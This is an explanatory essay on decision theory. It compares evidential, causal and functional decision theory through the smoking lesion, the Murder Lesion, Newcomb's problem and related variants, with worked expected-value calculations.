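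Still, the case undermines Demski's suggestion that EDT goes wrong when agents can't observe everything that affects their decisions, and that CDT corrects the error. Here, a robot's choice can carry useful information about its type, which CDT ignores.

### Two utility functions in one sum

The same commenter thought that the robots calculated wrongly in both versions. A smoke-lover gives some weight to the possibility that it is an ordinary robot but still uses a smoke-lover's utilities for that possibility. In Demski's version, it assigns a utility of 10 to smoking and not being destroyed. No robot gets that utility, because the hunter destroys all the smoke-lovers, and any robot that survives values smoking at −1.

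A consistent calculation would use each type's own utilities for the possibility that the robot belongs to that type. If half the robots are smoke-lovers, the values are:

| | Smoking | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Demski's payoffs | 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 | 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50 |
| Altered payoffs | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45 | 0 |

Every robot now gets the same answer, so a robot can't infer its type from its choice. Under both EDT and CDT, all the robots should smoke in Demski's version and abstain in the altered one.

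The repair has drawbacks. In the first version, ordinary robots smoke although they would rather not, and in the second, smoke-lovers miss out on a pleasure. The repair also requires a common scale for comparing the two types' utilities. But the diagnosis seems right, and it makes both versions weaker evidence about EDT and CDT, since each theory is using a sum that no sensible agent would use.

### The magic sword

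A third commenter defended CDT by retelling the altered version as a fairy tale. A kingdom contains good and evil people, who may not know which they are. An enchanted sword guides a good person to heroic deeds, which good people value, but it gives an evil person a terrible itch for life. A good person considering the sword assigns 10 to taking it if she is good, −90 if she is evil, and 0 to leaving it.

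The commenter thinks it is obvious that she should leave the sword if she believes most people are evil, because she is then probably evil herself, and says she should take it if she believes most people are good. But with these payoffs, CDT recommends taking the sword only if she is more than 90 per cent confident that she is good.

A real person might notice a warm feeling at the thought of heroic deeds and conclude that she is good. The commenter regards this feeling as extra information that the robots don't have, and holds that an agent without it should follow CDT.

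The story is persuasive partly because it leaves out who has taken the sword before. Suppose half the people in the kingdom are good and they all follow EDT. If the good people take the sword and the evil people leave it, every good person gains 10 and nobody itches, whereas under CDT nobody takes it. Someone who knew that only good people had taken the sword so far might reasonably think differently about taking it herself.

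### Demski's "gain" rule

Demski accepted that the altered payoffs were an excellent example. He wanted a rule that would use the information in a choice, as EDT does, without treating the choice as a way of controlling the robot's type. For a choice between two acts, he proposed picking the one with the larger gain:

gain of an act = E(U | act) − E(U | act, do(other act))

E stands for expected value. You first suppose you have chosen the act and update your beliefs accordingly. You then keep those beliefs and ask how much better the act is than the alternative.

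In Demski's version, a smoke-lover's gain is 10 for smoking and −10 for abstaining, so it smokes. Demski worried that his argument was circular because it assumed that smoking was a sign of being a smoke-lover. The argument doesn't need that assumption, since a smoke-lover is better off by 10 if it smokes, whether or not the hunter destroys it.

In the altered version, if smoking shows that a robot is a smoke-lover, the gain from smoking is 10. Demski first put the gain from abstaining at 0, but the commenter corrected him. A robot that abstains has learned that it may well not be a smoke-lover, so the alternative of smoking looks terrible:

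gain of abstaining = 90 − 100 × P(L | abstain)

The gain from abstaining exceeds 10 unless the probability is at least 80 per cent. When half the robots are smoke-lovers, the probability is at most 50 per cent, so the gain is at least 40. Smoke-lovers who follow the rule therefore abstain, as they would under CDT. Demski conceded that the rule achieved less than he had thought.

The commenter compared the rule to Ralph Wedgwood's Benchmark Theory, which follows CDT when one act is dominant and behaves more like EDT otherwise. He suspected that such theories could lead someone to prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Demski noticed that the rule resembles Jeffrey's ratifiability, but that doesn't settle the altered version either, because smoking looks best to a smoke-lover that supposes it has decided to smoke, and likewise for abstaining.

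A further comment gave a case meant to separate EDT from CDT without relying on ignorance about preferences. An agent may attempt a mission with a 50 per cent chance of success, worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. For 10 units, it can first run a computation that will change its estimate of that chance to 1 or 99 per cent. Under CDT it should run the computation, which is worth 0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000) − 10 = 34.5, whereas attempting the mission straight away is worth −450.

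The commenter argued that followers of EDT could not consistently run the computation. If they always ran it, every agent who attempted the mission would have a 99 per cent estimate, so attempting it would look like good news and they would be tempted to skip the computation. The commenter expected them to usually run it but sometimes attempt the mission without it. Demski answered that EDT uses everything the agent knows, including the fact that it hasn't run the computation yet. Agents who attempt the mission without running it do badly, so EDT also recommends running it. The commenter came to see the example as showing how badly designed an agent has to be before EDT and CDT disagree.

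### The Murder Lesion

In the Murder Lesion, Egan changes the role of the lesion. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. Shooting will turn out very well for her if she hits him and very badly if she misses, because Alfred always finds out. She is a good shot, so she thinks she would probably hit him. But she knows of a brain lesion that tends to make people attempt murder and also makes their aim fail at the critical moment. Most people who shoot have the lesion, so most of them miss.

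Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use a version with exact numbers that the philosopher James Joyce had discussed. Alfred is a despot, and the only question is whether shooting at him would leave the country better off. A fifth of the population have the lesion. Of these people, 80 per cent would shoot, and they always miss. Only 10 per cent of the others would shoot, and they always hit. In a population of 1,000, the numbers are:

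| | Shoot | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 160, who all miss | 40 |
| Without the lesion | 80, who all hit | 720 |

A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and refraining 0. If Mary takes these frequencies as her own credences, her initial credence in the lesion is 20 per cent. Under CDT, the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so she should shoot. But two thirds of shooters have the lesion, so under EDT the expected value of shooting is 2/3 × (−30) + 1/3 × 10 = −16.7, and she should refrain.

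Egan's own payoffs are 10 for a hit and −10 for a miss. With the same frequencies, these give shooting a value of 6 under CDT and −3.3 under EDT, so the theories still disagree.

Egan thinks it would be irrational for Mary to shoot. He accepts that Susan should smoke, and argues that CDT gets her case right and Mary's wrong for the same reason, which is that it keeps the agent's credence in the lesion fixed while comparing her acts. This does no harm in Susan's case, because smoking adds 10 to her utility whether or not she has the lesion. But the lesion determines whether Mary's shot will hit, so CDT ignores evidence that her choice provides about what shooting would cause.

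Egan objects that CDT can recommend an act that you confidently expect to turn out worse than the alternative. In another of his examples, you can travel back in time and want to save a document lost in the fire at the library of Alexandria. You have enough skill and help to be confident that you would succeed if you tried to prevent the fire. But you also know that the fire happened, so any attempt will fail. CDT recommends trying to prevent it, even if you could quietly remove the document beforehand.

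Some people told Egan they had no clear sense that it was irrational for Mary to shoot. He found more agreement about his Psychopath Button, in which Paul can kill all psychopaths by pressing a button but is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Egan says he needs only one successful example. He concludes that both EDT and CDT are wrong but offers no replacement.

The online discussion *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* gives Susan's story the same structure. In this version, the gene makes people smoke and makes smoking dangerous for them. Suppose that smoking always gives carriers cancer and that nobody else gets it. If 5 per cent of people have the gene, CDT initially values smoking at 10 − 5 = 5 and recommends it. If 90 per cent of carriers and only 1 per cent of other people smoke, about 83 per cent of smokers are carriers. EDT then values smoking at about −73 and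 recommends abstaining.

According to the discussion, CDT would also advise against smoking if the gene were common. With these payoffs, "common" means that more than 10 per cent of the population has the gene.

### The causalist reply from deliberation

Causalists reply that Egan has stopped Mary's deliberation too early. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, points out that CDT tells people to use their current credences, which can change as they deliberate. Mary begins by thinking that she probably won't shoot and so probably doesn't have the lesion. CDT then favours shooting. But if she notices that she is leaning towards shooting, she should become more confident that she has the lesion:

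| Credence that she will shoot | Credence in the lesion | CDT value of shooting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3% | 7.9 |
| 24% | 20% | 2 |
| 32% | 25% | 0 |
| 100% | 66.7% | −16.7 |

Refraining is always worth 0, so CDT recommends refraining if Mary is confident that she will shoot, and shooting if she is confident that she will refrain. Armendt argues that Egan judges CDT's initial advice by the beliefs Mary has later, when CDT's advice has changed too.

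Armendt also doubts the intuition that only refraining is rational. Thinking about shooting makes Mary suspect that she has the lesion, which makes refraining look better. But deciding to refrain suggests that she doesn't have it, which makes shooting look better again. He sees no reason for her to stop reasoning after the first step.

Philosophers call decisions like this unstable. The standard example is Death in Damascus, in which Death has predicted where a man will be tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the more the man is inclined to go to one city, the better the other looks.

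If Mary adjusts her credences gradually, she ends up about 32 per cent confident that she will shoot. Both acts are then worth 0, so she has no reason to change her mind. Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational person must always be in such an equilibrium. Joyce argues that Mary should use all the free information that deliberation gives her, so only her credences at equilibrium count. Armendt doesn't think she has to reach equilibrium, since deliberation can take time and effort, and following CDT is right for her credences whenever she stops. In practice, someone who recognises a problem of this kind can simply pick an act.

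This is a good answer to the charge that CDT tells Mary to do what she expects to go badly. It doesn't support Egan's verdict, though, because Mary may still shoot. *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that this is irrational, since followers of CDT who sometimes shoot do predictably worse than people who never shoot. If the correlation is nearly perfect, the CDT followers shoot 25 per cent of the time and average −7.5.

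The paper says that the rate of shooting is 25 per cent however strong the correlation is, but that figure is Mary's credence in the lesion at equilibrium. It matches the rate of shooting only when the correlation is nearly perfect. With the frequencies given above, Mary would shoot about 32 per cent of the time, for an average of −5.4.

A causalist can answer that the loss depends on how Mary breaks the tie. If she uses a random device unconnected to the lesion, the result gives her no evidence about her aim, and shooting is still worth 0 by her credences. She should expect to do worse only if the lesion influences which act she picks.

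Cantwell, in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, also argues that Egan judges CDT using a description of the case that is inconsistent with the one CDT evaluates. But Cantwell still sees a problem, because CDT can recommend an act that no longer looks best once the agent has decided on it. Ahmed argues that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is also right about Egan's cases. This doesn't settle either dispute, since an evidentialist can reject CDT in both.

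### An evidentialist compromise

*Egan and Agents* tries to modify EDT so that it gives the popular verdict in both kinds of case. The paper proposes a test in which you suppose first that you have something your choice can't affect, such as a medical condition, and then that you don't. If EDT would mislead you on either supposition, you know in advance that you shouldn't use it in its usual form.

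The paper's equivalent of Susan is Coco, who loves chocolate and knows that a condition causes both chocolate-eating and migraines. EDT makes abstaining look better than it is if Coco has the condition, and makes eating chocolate look worse than it is if he doesn't. Either way, EDT compares eating and abstaining as if they differed in whether he has the condition, when he knows they don't.

In these cases, the agent should replace his credences in the condition with "fictive" ones that are the same for every act, and use them only to make the decision. The simplest choice is the average of his credences given each act. For Susan, the average of 80 and 20 per cent is 50 per cent. Smoking is then worth −40 and abstaining −50, so she smokes.

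The paper applies the method to the Psychopath Button, but the method also works on Mary's case. Her credence in the lesion is 66.7 per cent given that she shoots and 5.3 per cent given that she refrains, and the average of the two is 36 per cent. Shooting is then worth 0.36 × (−30) + 0.64 × 10 = −4.4, so she should refrain.

That result depends on the payoffs. If a miss loses Mary only 10, as in Egan's version, the same average makes shooting worth 2.8, so the method recommends shooting, although ordinary EDT recommends refraining. The paper allows an agent to give more weight to the dangerous possibility when a mistake could be disastrous, but it gives no exact rule for doing so, which means the method can be adjusted to fit whichever verdict seems right. The method also requires the agent to know what her acts can't affect, so it uses causal information, as CDT does, even if its motivation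 is evidential.

### Is the Murder Lesion well defined?

Demski cites *Cheating Death in Damascus* as showing that the Murder Lesion is ill-posed in much the same way as the original smoking problem. The paper calls the case "underspecified" for functional decision theory (FDT), the theory that Levinstein and Soares defend. An agent following FDT considers which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, whereas an agent following CDT considers which act would.

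A fixed procedure always gives the same output for the same inputs, so a lesion can no more change that output than it can change the answer to a sum. If Mary's act always matched the output of FDT, the lesion could not make her more likely to shoot. Something else must therefore sometimes determine what she does, but the story leaves it unspecified. According to the paper, CDT avoids this problem because a causalist can treat Mary as intervening directly on her act.

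Levinstein and Soares fill in the details in one possible way. Everyone is born with one of two programs. With probability y, the first program shoots automatically and the second refrains automatically. Otherwise, both do whatever FDT recommends. People with the lesion are more likely to have the first program. FDT makes a difference only in the remaining fraction 1 − y of cases, and in those cases 20 per cent of people have the lesion, as in the whole population. Recommending shooting therefore adds:

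(1 − y) × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2y

This is positive unless the programs always ignore FDT, so FDT recommends shooting. People who shoot may still do worse on average than people who refrain, because many of them shoot automatically. The paper replies that FDT cannot control the automatic shooting.

That reply closely resembles the one causalists give about Susan, and it makes the paper's criticism of CDT look uneven. CDT fails in a version where the correlation affects deliberate choices, while FDT succeeds in one where the correlation comes only from automatic choices. If Mary knew that the programs worked as described and that hers was following her decision, CDT would also value shooting at 2. EDT would agree, because her decision would give her no evidence about the lesion. MIRI, a research institute that studies decision theory, announced the work in *New paper* (2017), which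 lists the Murder Lesion among the cases where CDT fails and EDT succeeds. The example in the paper itself shows that this classification depends on how the lesion affects the choice.

### The amendments compared

The table assumes that half the robots are smoke-lovers and that Mary's case has the frequencies given above. The first row gives Susan's original case for comparison.

| Case | What it changes | EDT's advice | CDT's advice |
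|---|---|---|---|
| Susan, with the survey's figures | Nothing | Abstain | Smoke |
| Smoking robots | Unknown preferences replace the lesion | Smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the accident rate; others abstain | Smoke-lovers smoke; others abstain |
| Robots with altered payoffs | Smoking benefits only smoke-lovers that the hunter will destroy | Smoke-lovers smoke if the others do, and otherwise abstain | Abstain |
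| Robots that use each type's own utilities, Demski's payoffs | Every robot makes the same calculation | Smoke | Smoke |
| Robots that use each type's own utilities, altered payoffs | Every robot makes the same calculation | Abstain | Abstain |
| Mission with an optional computation | The agent can improve its estimate before acting | Run the computation | Run the computation |
| Murder Lesion | The lesion makes the act fail | Refrain | Shoot at first; either act at equilibrium |
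| Murder Lesion with automatic programs | The lesion affects only automatic choices | Shoot, if Mary knows she is in control | Shoot, if Mary knows she is in control |
| Gene that makes smoking dangerous | Smoking causes cancer, but only in carriers | Abstain | Smoke at first, if under 10% have the gene |

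## Comparison with Newcomb's problem

Nearly everyone who discusses Susan's case thinks she should smoke. There is no such agreement about Newcomb's problem, even though it seems to have the same causal structure, and many people would smoke but take only one box. If Susan should smoke because abstaining can't remove the lesion, it seems you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because leaving one behind can't change what is in the other.

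### The two problems side by side

A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already examined you. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and otherwise she left it empty. Whichever choice people make, she is right 99 per cent of the time.

The EDT values are:

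- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends taking one box. CDT recommends taking both, because you get $1,000 more that way whether the opaque box is full or empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the smoking lesion matching payoffs. Smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding a fatal cancer is worth $1 million. Of the people with the lesion, 99 per cent get the cancer, compared with 1 per cent of everyone else. The parts of the two problems then correspond:

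| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| The state of your brain that the predictor reads | The lesion |
| Taking both boxes | Smoking |
| An empty opaque box | Cancer |
| The extra $1,000 | The pleasure of smoking |

The state of your brain is a common cause, since it leads you to take both boxes and leads the predictor to leave the opaque box empty.

Under EDT, Susan should abstain if smoking raises her probability of cancer by more than 10 percentage points, because smoking is worth a tenth as much to her as avoiding cancer. In Newcomb's problem, the small prize is a thousandth of the large one, so taking one box only has to raise the probability of the large prize by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the predictor's accuracy is R, the increase is R − (1 − R) = 2R − 1. As Neal notes, EDT favors taking one box whenever R is above 0.5005, which is barely better than guessing.

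### Can you smoke and take one box?

Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent can't consistently do both. In each problem, something your act can't affect settles whether you get the large prize, and you then decide whether to add a small one. There are three main positions:

| View of the two problems | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| They are alike, and only what you can affect matters (CDT) | Both boxes | Smoke |
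| They are alike, and evidence matters too (some evidentialists) | One box | Abstain |
| They differ in a way that matters (functional decision theory) | One box | Smoke |

Causalists can use Susan's case to argue for taking both boxes. They say that abstaining from smoking is clearly irrational, and that taking one box is irrational for the same reason. People who take one box end up richer, but Joyce and others say this is because the predictor rewards irrationality.

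An evidentialist can make the comparison in the opposite direction. In the online essay *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017), Treutlein grants that a smoker who notices a tickle learns nothing more about her health from smoking. But if she has noticed no tickle, her choice is still evidence about her health, and he thinks she should use it.

The tickle defence lets EDT recommend smoking, but it can also lead EDT to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Eells's version of EDT does both. Neal objects, as he does in the lesion case, that Eells assumes perfect rationality, which would also make everyone's choice of boxes trivial to predict. Ahmed follows EDT but smokes and takes only one box. He thinks that Susan's desires are already evidence that she has the lesion, so smoking adds none, whereas people facing Newcomb's problem have no evidence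 that sets them apart from everyone else who faces it.

### Functional decision theory

As in the Murder Lesion, functional decision theory (FDT) compares the possible outputs of an agent's decision procedure, which it treats as a fixed mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, you can be fairly sure the other will too, although neither affects the other. They say that two systems computing the same function "subjunctively depend" on it.

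In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of your decision function. If you suppose that the function returns "take both boxes", you should also suppose that her model returned the same output and that she left the box empty. FDT therefore compares $990,000 with $11,000, as EDT does. But Susan's cancer isn't caused by a prediction of her decision. Her probability of cancer is the same whichever output she supposes, so smoking is worth $1,000 more than not smoking.

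A causal diagram of Newcomb's problem can include an extra node for the decision function, with arrows from that node to both your choice and the prediction. In the same kind of diagram for Susan's case, an arrow runs from the node to smoking but not to cancer. In Newcomb's problem, CDT intervenes on the choice itself, which leaves the prediction unchanged. FDT in effect intervenes on the function, so the prediction changes along with the choice.

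Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with an argument from Yudkowsky's 2010 monograph. Suppose you offer a follower of CDT a binding commitment to take one box, before the predictor has made a prediction, and another to give up smoking, before any cancer spreads. She would gladly accept the first, because it makes the million much more likely, and refuse the second, because it does nothing for her health. So the two problems must differ in some way that matters to decisions.

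Committing to take one box in Newcomb's problem does differ from committing not to smoke, but a causal decision theorist can explain the difference without functional decision theory (FDT). The commitment to take one box is worth making because it comes before the prediction and affects it. It doesn't follow that someone who made no commitment should leave $1,000 behind once the predictor has gone.

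Yudkowsky and Soares also compare how much utility an agent would get on average from facing both problems. Suppose that half the population has the lesion and that it is equally common among followers of each theory. The averages are:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $11,000 | $501,000 | $512,000 |
| EDT | $990,000 | $500,000 | $1,490,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $501,000 | $1,491,000 |

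FDT does best, though it beats EDT only by the value of a cigarette. A causalist will object that followers of CDT do badly in Newcomb's problem only because the predictor left their opaque box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can be rigged against a theory. For example, a predictor could reward only people who always choose the alphabetically first option, and this would be no reason to choose that way. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor bases the reward only on which choice it predicts, not on how people reach it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

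FDT has struggled to gain acceptance in academic philosophy. *On Functional Decision Theory* is by a referee who recommended major revisions to a paper on FDT. The journal's editors rejected the paper because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems. The referee also thinks the theory is wrong.

One difficulty is distinguishing predictors from lesions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model of the agent weakens the dependence without removing it. But a predictor might use something much cruder than a model, such as a blood sample.

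### The two-boxing gene

Caspar Oesterheld described a predictor of this kind in the online essay *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* (2015). In his example, a study has found that most people who take both boxes have a certain gene and that people who take one box don't. Omega, the imaginary predictor in many of these discussions, looks at your DNA and puts $1 million in the opaque box only if you lack the gene.

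Omega does little here except award money based on people's genes, so Oesterheld suggests leaving it out of the diagram. The gene then both leads people to take two boxes and costs them the million, just as the gene in Yudkowsky's chewing gum problem both leads people to chew gum and gives them abscesses. Oesterheld expected most of his readers to take one box, and asked how this problem differed from the chewing gum problem.

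Wei Dai answered on behalf of updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT. If followers of UDT take both boxes, any genes that incline people towards UDT will be correlated with taking both boxes. If they take one box, those genes won't be. What they should do depends on how Omega chose the gene:

- Omega may have picked a gene at random that happens to be correlated with taking both boxes. The same number of people then get the million whatever followers of UDT do, so they should take both boxes for the extra $1,000.
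- Omega may have looked for the most common gene correlated with taking both boxes. The choice that followers of UDT make can then affect which gene Omega uses, so they should take one box.

Dai thinks the chewing gum problem resembles the random pick, because nothing searches for genes correlated with chewing gum and then gives their carriers abscesses.

Oesterheld objected that the body always reads the abscess gene, just as Omega always reads the two-boxing gene. This is true, but Dai's point concerns why that gene is read rather than another. The abscess gene would go on causing abscesses even if everyone gave up gum, whereas an Omega that searched for correlations would test for a different gene if all carriers of the two-boxing gene started taking one box.

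Another commenter thought the answer depended on who took part in the study. If the subjects chose on impulse or had never heard of the correlation, their choices are poor evidence about someone who has thought the problem through, and she can take both boxes or smoke. If they knew what she knows and reasoned as she does, the study is rather like a simulation of her. Oesterheld replied that the researchers could have told their subjects about an earlier study, which would put them in her position. This is the reference-class problem again, and it affects the gene and lesion problems equally.

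### Coin flip creation

Treutlein designed the coin flip creation problem to leave no doubt about where the correlation comes from. Omega tells you that it created you and tossed a coin that day. If the coin landed heads, Omega put $1 million in the opaque box and made you so that you would take only that box in this problem. If it landed tails, Omega left the opaque box empty and made you so that you would take both boxes. You don't know how Omega fixed your choice. It may have given you a whole decision theory or added a single rule to an ordinary human brain.

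Everyone who takes one box gets $1 million and everyone who takes both gets $1,000, so EDT recommends taking one. CDT recommends taking both, because you can't affect the coin. Treutlein expects the family of theories that includes FDT to agree with CDT, because a coin is not a decision procedure. He thinks one-boxing is plainly the winning choice and that the case has the same structure as the smoking lesion.

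In a second version, Omega creates you in the same way but then simulates your decision and fills the box according to the result. Treutlein thinks UDT would probably recommend taking one box here, because the simulation runs your decision procedure. He finds this odd, since each choice goes with the same payoff as before. A supporter of UDT could reply that in the second version a different decision would have led to a different payoff. But Omega has fixed your decision in both versions, so this difference never affects what anyone receives.

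In the essay's discussion, a commenter replied with a story about three gurus, one teaching CDT, one EDT and one a theory from the FDT family. Omega tosses the coin six times, gets three heads and three tails, and gives each guru one child of each kind to raise. Whatever they learn, the heads children take one box and get $1 million, and the tails children take both and get $1,000. The tails child who learned EDT tries to take one box but mysteriously takes both. Each guru's pupils average $500,500, so learning EDT makes no one richer.

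Treutlein answered that if lessons could change how the children decide, the coin would no longer determine their choices. If it does determine them, Omega could have made the tails children so that they never find the argument for taking one box convincing and willingly take both. Then no child acts against its own decision, but this doesn't answer the commenter's main point that nobody does better by learning EDT. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a child whose teacher persuaded it before the prediction to take one box would get the million.

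Another commenter thought that a self-interested follower of UDT would take one box after all, because she could prove from the description that taking one box implies finding the million. Treutlein asked whether she could also prove that someone who doesn't smoke is less likely to have the gene. The commenter wouldn't answer without a more precise version of the smoking lesion. Treutlein guessed that a precise version would no longer be an argument against EDT.

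People who know these theories well disagree about what the theories recommend, even in a problem short enough to state in one paragraph. The distinction between a predictor and a lesion is clear in the two original problems but not yet exact enough to apply to every case in between.

### A lesion that never fails

Susan's lesion only makes smoking more likely, whereas Newcomb's predictor is often close to perfect. The online essay *Counterfactuals* removes this difference by supposing that the predictor is perfect, that everyone with the lesion smokes and gets cancer, and that nobody without it smokes or gets cancer. Anyone who smokes or takes both boxes then gets a small gain and a big loss, and anyone who abstains or takes one box gets neither.

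With Susan's utilities, every smoker gets −90 and every abstainer gets 0. The dominance argument compares these payoffs with −100 for a carrier who abstains and 10 for a non-carrier who smokes, but no such people exist. If Susan starts out 50 per cent confident that she has the lesion, the expected utility under CDT is still −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining.

The essay suggests two reasons why we still find it easier to imagine an abstainer smoking without the lesion than someone taking both boxes when a perfect predictor expected one. The lesion is outside the part of the brain that decides, and it influences that part by releasing hormones. We can imagine the hormones failing to arrive, which contradicts the story but not the laws of physics. It is much harder to imagine a decision separately from the brain that makes it.

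The other reason is that the predictor's only role is to predict your choice, so if she gets it wrong, we feel that we are no longer discussing the same problem. But a lesion that fails to make someone smoke can still cause cancer, so the smoking lesion problem seems unchanged. The essay concludes that linguistic convention partly determines which suppositions we accept.

This plausibly explains why the two cases feel different, but it doesn't show that we should decide differently in them. Someone who wants to avoid cancer has no obvious reason to care whether a supposition preserves the point of a story.

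Some people would say that an agent with such a lesion has no choice to make. Treutlein answered the same objection to coin flip creation by saying that physics determines everyone's decisions, including those of people facing Newcomb's problem. Even an agent who knew her own source code would have to treat her decision as open while making it.

According to Neal, the philosopher John Pollock thought that if a predictor relies on a property that determines what you do even when you deliberate, your choice only seems voluntary. Neal objects that if the property makes your choice involuntary, it does so whether or not a predictor uses it.

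Perfect correlation alone doesn't seem to take away Susan's choice. If every carrier smokes because the lesion makes them want to, they are still choosing in the ordinary sense, but the tickle defence then applies to anyone who notices the desire. If the lesion instead moves a carrier's hand whatever she decides, she has no choice about smoking, so advice about it is no use to her. The hard case is a lesion that affects her reasoning in a way she can't detect, as in Neal's world, where the lesion affects which decision rule people follow.

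### When the decision rule affects the prediction

Sjölander compares the two problems by their causal structure rather than by asking whether a predictor is like a lesion. In his model of Newcomb's problem, the predictor may use background facts about people, such as their age, sex and education, which may also influence which decision theory they follow. The main difference from his model of the smoking lesion is an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. For example, the predictor might detect eye movements or brain activity that depend on how the person decides.

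Because of this arrow, a decision theory can affect people's winnings other than through their choices, so his earlier proof that CDT never does worse than EDT doesn't apply. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Suppose that a policy-maker could make everyone follow CDT or make everyone follow EDT, and let Δ be the difference this makes to the prediction:

Δ = P(predicted to take both, if everyone follows CDT) − P(predicted to take both, if everyone follows EDT)

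Moving everyone from EDT to CDT gains each person x, because they now take both boxes, but costs them zΔ on average, because the predictor leaves more boxes empty. CDT therefore does better when:

Δ < x/z

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001. If the predictor uses only people's age, sex and education, Δ is 0 and CDT does better by $1,000. If she would be right 99 per cent of the time under either policy, Δ is 0.98 and EDT does better by $979,000.

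EDT uses the same threshold, x/z, but applies it to a different quantity. It compares the probability that the predictor expected you to take both boxes, given that you take both, with the same probability given that you take one. If the first is higher by more than x/z, EDT recommends taking one box. Background facts alone can produce that correlation. Someone facing a predictor who looks only at age and education may therefore have good evidential grounds for taking one box, although making everyone do so would cost each person $1,000. In that case, Newcomb's problem has the same structure as Susan's.

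Sjölander also considers rules that take both boxes with some probability p. If q(p) is the chance that the predictor expects both, the average winnings are xp + z(1 − q(p)), and he says the best intermediate rule is where the slope of q equals x/z. This holds only if q gets steeper as p rises, since otherwise that point can be the worst rule. If q(p) = p², for example, the best p is 0.0005, which earns 25 cents more on average than always taking one box.

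The test assumes that the policy-maker acts before the predictor does. It shows which rule to teach people, but a causalist can accept the result and still take both boxes once the prediction has been made.

### Predictors who use statistics

Neal argues that any predictor who could exist today would be like the lesion. She would sort people into categories by traits such as birthplace, brain size and whether they had studied philosophy, and find out how often people in each category took one box.

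In one of his examples, 80 per cent of people belong to a category where 5 per cent take one box, and 20 per cent belong to a category where 55 per cent do. The predictor fills the box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9 per cent of the larger one. In a population of 10,000, the numbers are approximately:

| | Take one box | Find the million | Take both boxes | Find the million |
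|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger category | 400 | 56 | 7,600 | 1,056 |
| Smaller category | 1,100 | 1,100 | 900 | 900 |
| Everyone | 1,500 | 1,156 | 8,500 | 1,956 |

The million is there for 77 per cent of people who take one box and 23 per cent of those who take both, so the predictor is 77 per cent accurate for each group. According to EDT, someone who doesn't know her category should take one box, since this has an expected value of $770,000, compared with $231,000 for taking both. But within each category, people find the million equally often whichever choice they make. This is the same pattern as in Susan's survey, with the category in place of the lesion.

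Neal leads up to this conclusion with an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one prediction for everybody. You learn that either 80 or 20 per cent of people take one box, but not which. The predictor knows, and puts $1 million in everyone's opaque box if most people take one box. If you think you are typical and consider the two possibilities equally likely beforehand, taking one box makes you 80 per cent confident that the million is there. Under EDT, taking one box is therefore worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000. Yet everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so people who take both boxes always leave $1,000 richer than people who take one, and the challenge "why aren't you rich?" doesn't work against them.

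People may not find this persuasive when they face the boxes themselves. Neal discusses an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. The program did not exist, and only about a dollar was at stake, but 65 per cent took one box. Neal thinks that uncertainty about the causes encourages a kind of magical thinking. The lesion problem has two possibilities, and it is easy to see that smoking is better in both, but a real predictor's success might depend on many influences, most of them unknown to you.

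Pollock tried to make the causes clearer by supposing that the predictor relies on a gene and that you can pay $500 to test which variant you have. You would take both boxes after the test whatever the result, so Pollock concluded that you should take both without paying. Ahmed objected that your choice is evidence about the opaque box's contents only before the test, so different acts can be rational before and after it.

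Neal thinks that under EDT people in the corresponding lesion case should pay for a test, which seems clearly irrational to him. With the survey's credences, however, Susan should refuse even a free scan under EDT, and you should likewise refuse a free test before choosing boxes. If each variant is equally common and the predictor is 80 per cent accurate, taking a free test and then both boxes is worth $501,000, while taking one box untested is worth $800,000. Under EDT you should pay $500 for the test only if you are already almost certain to take one box, because then the test's only effect is to let you take the extra $1,000.

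### Predictors who simulate you

Neal gives a different answer for predictors who are almost never wrong. He doubts that anyone could predict people with, say, 99.99 per cent accuracy except by simulating their thoughts in detail. He assumes that such a simulation would be conscious and could not know that it was a simulation. While you are deciding, you therefore can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation.

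This changes what your decision can cause. If you are real, taking both boxes gains you $1,000. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real person's box. If the two possibilities are equally likely, taking one box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. CDT therefore recommends taking one box, and would even if you thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that you were the simulation. Neal and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had each made versions of this argument before.

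The argument works only if the simulated person cares what the real one receives. If you wouldn't care about the money after learning that you were a simulation, only the possibility that you are real matters to your choice, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

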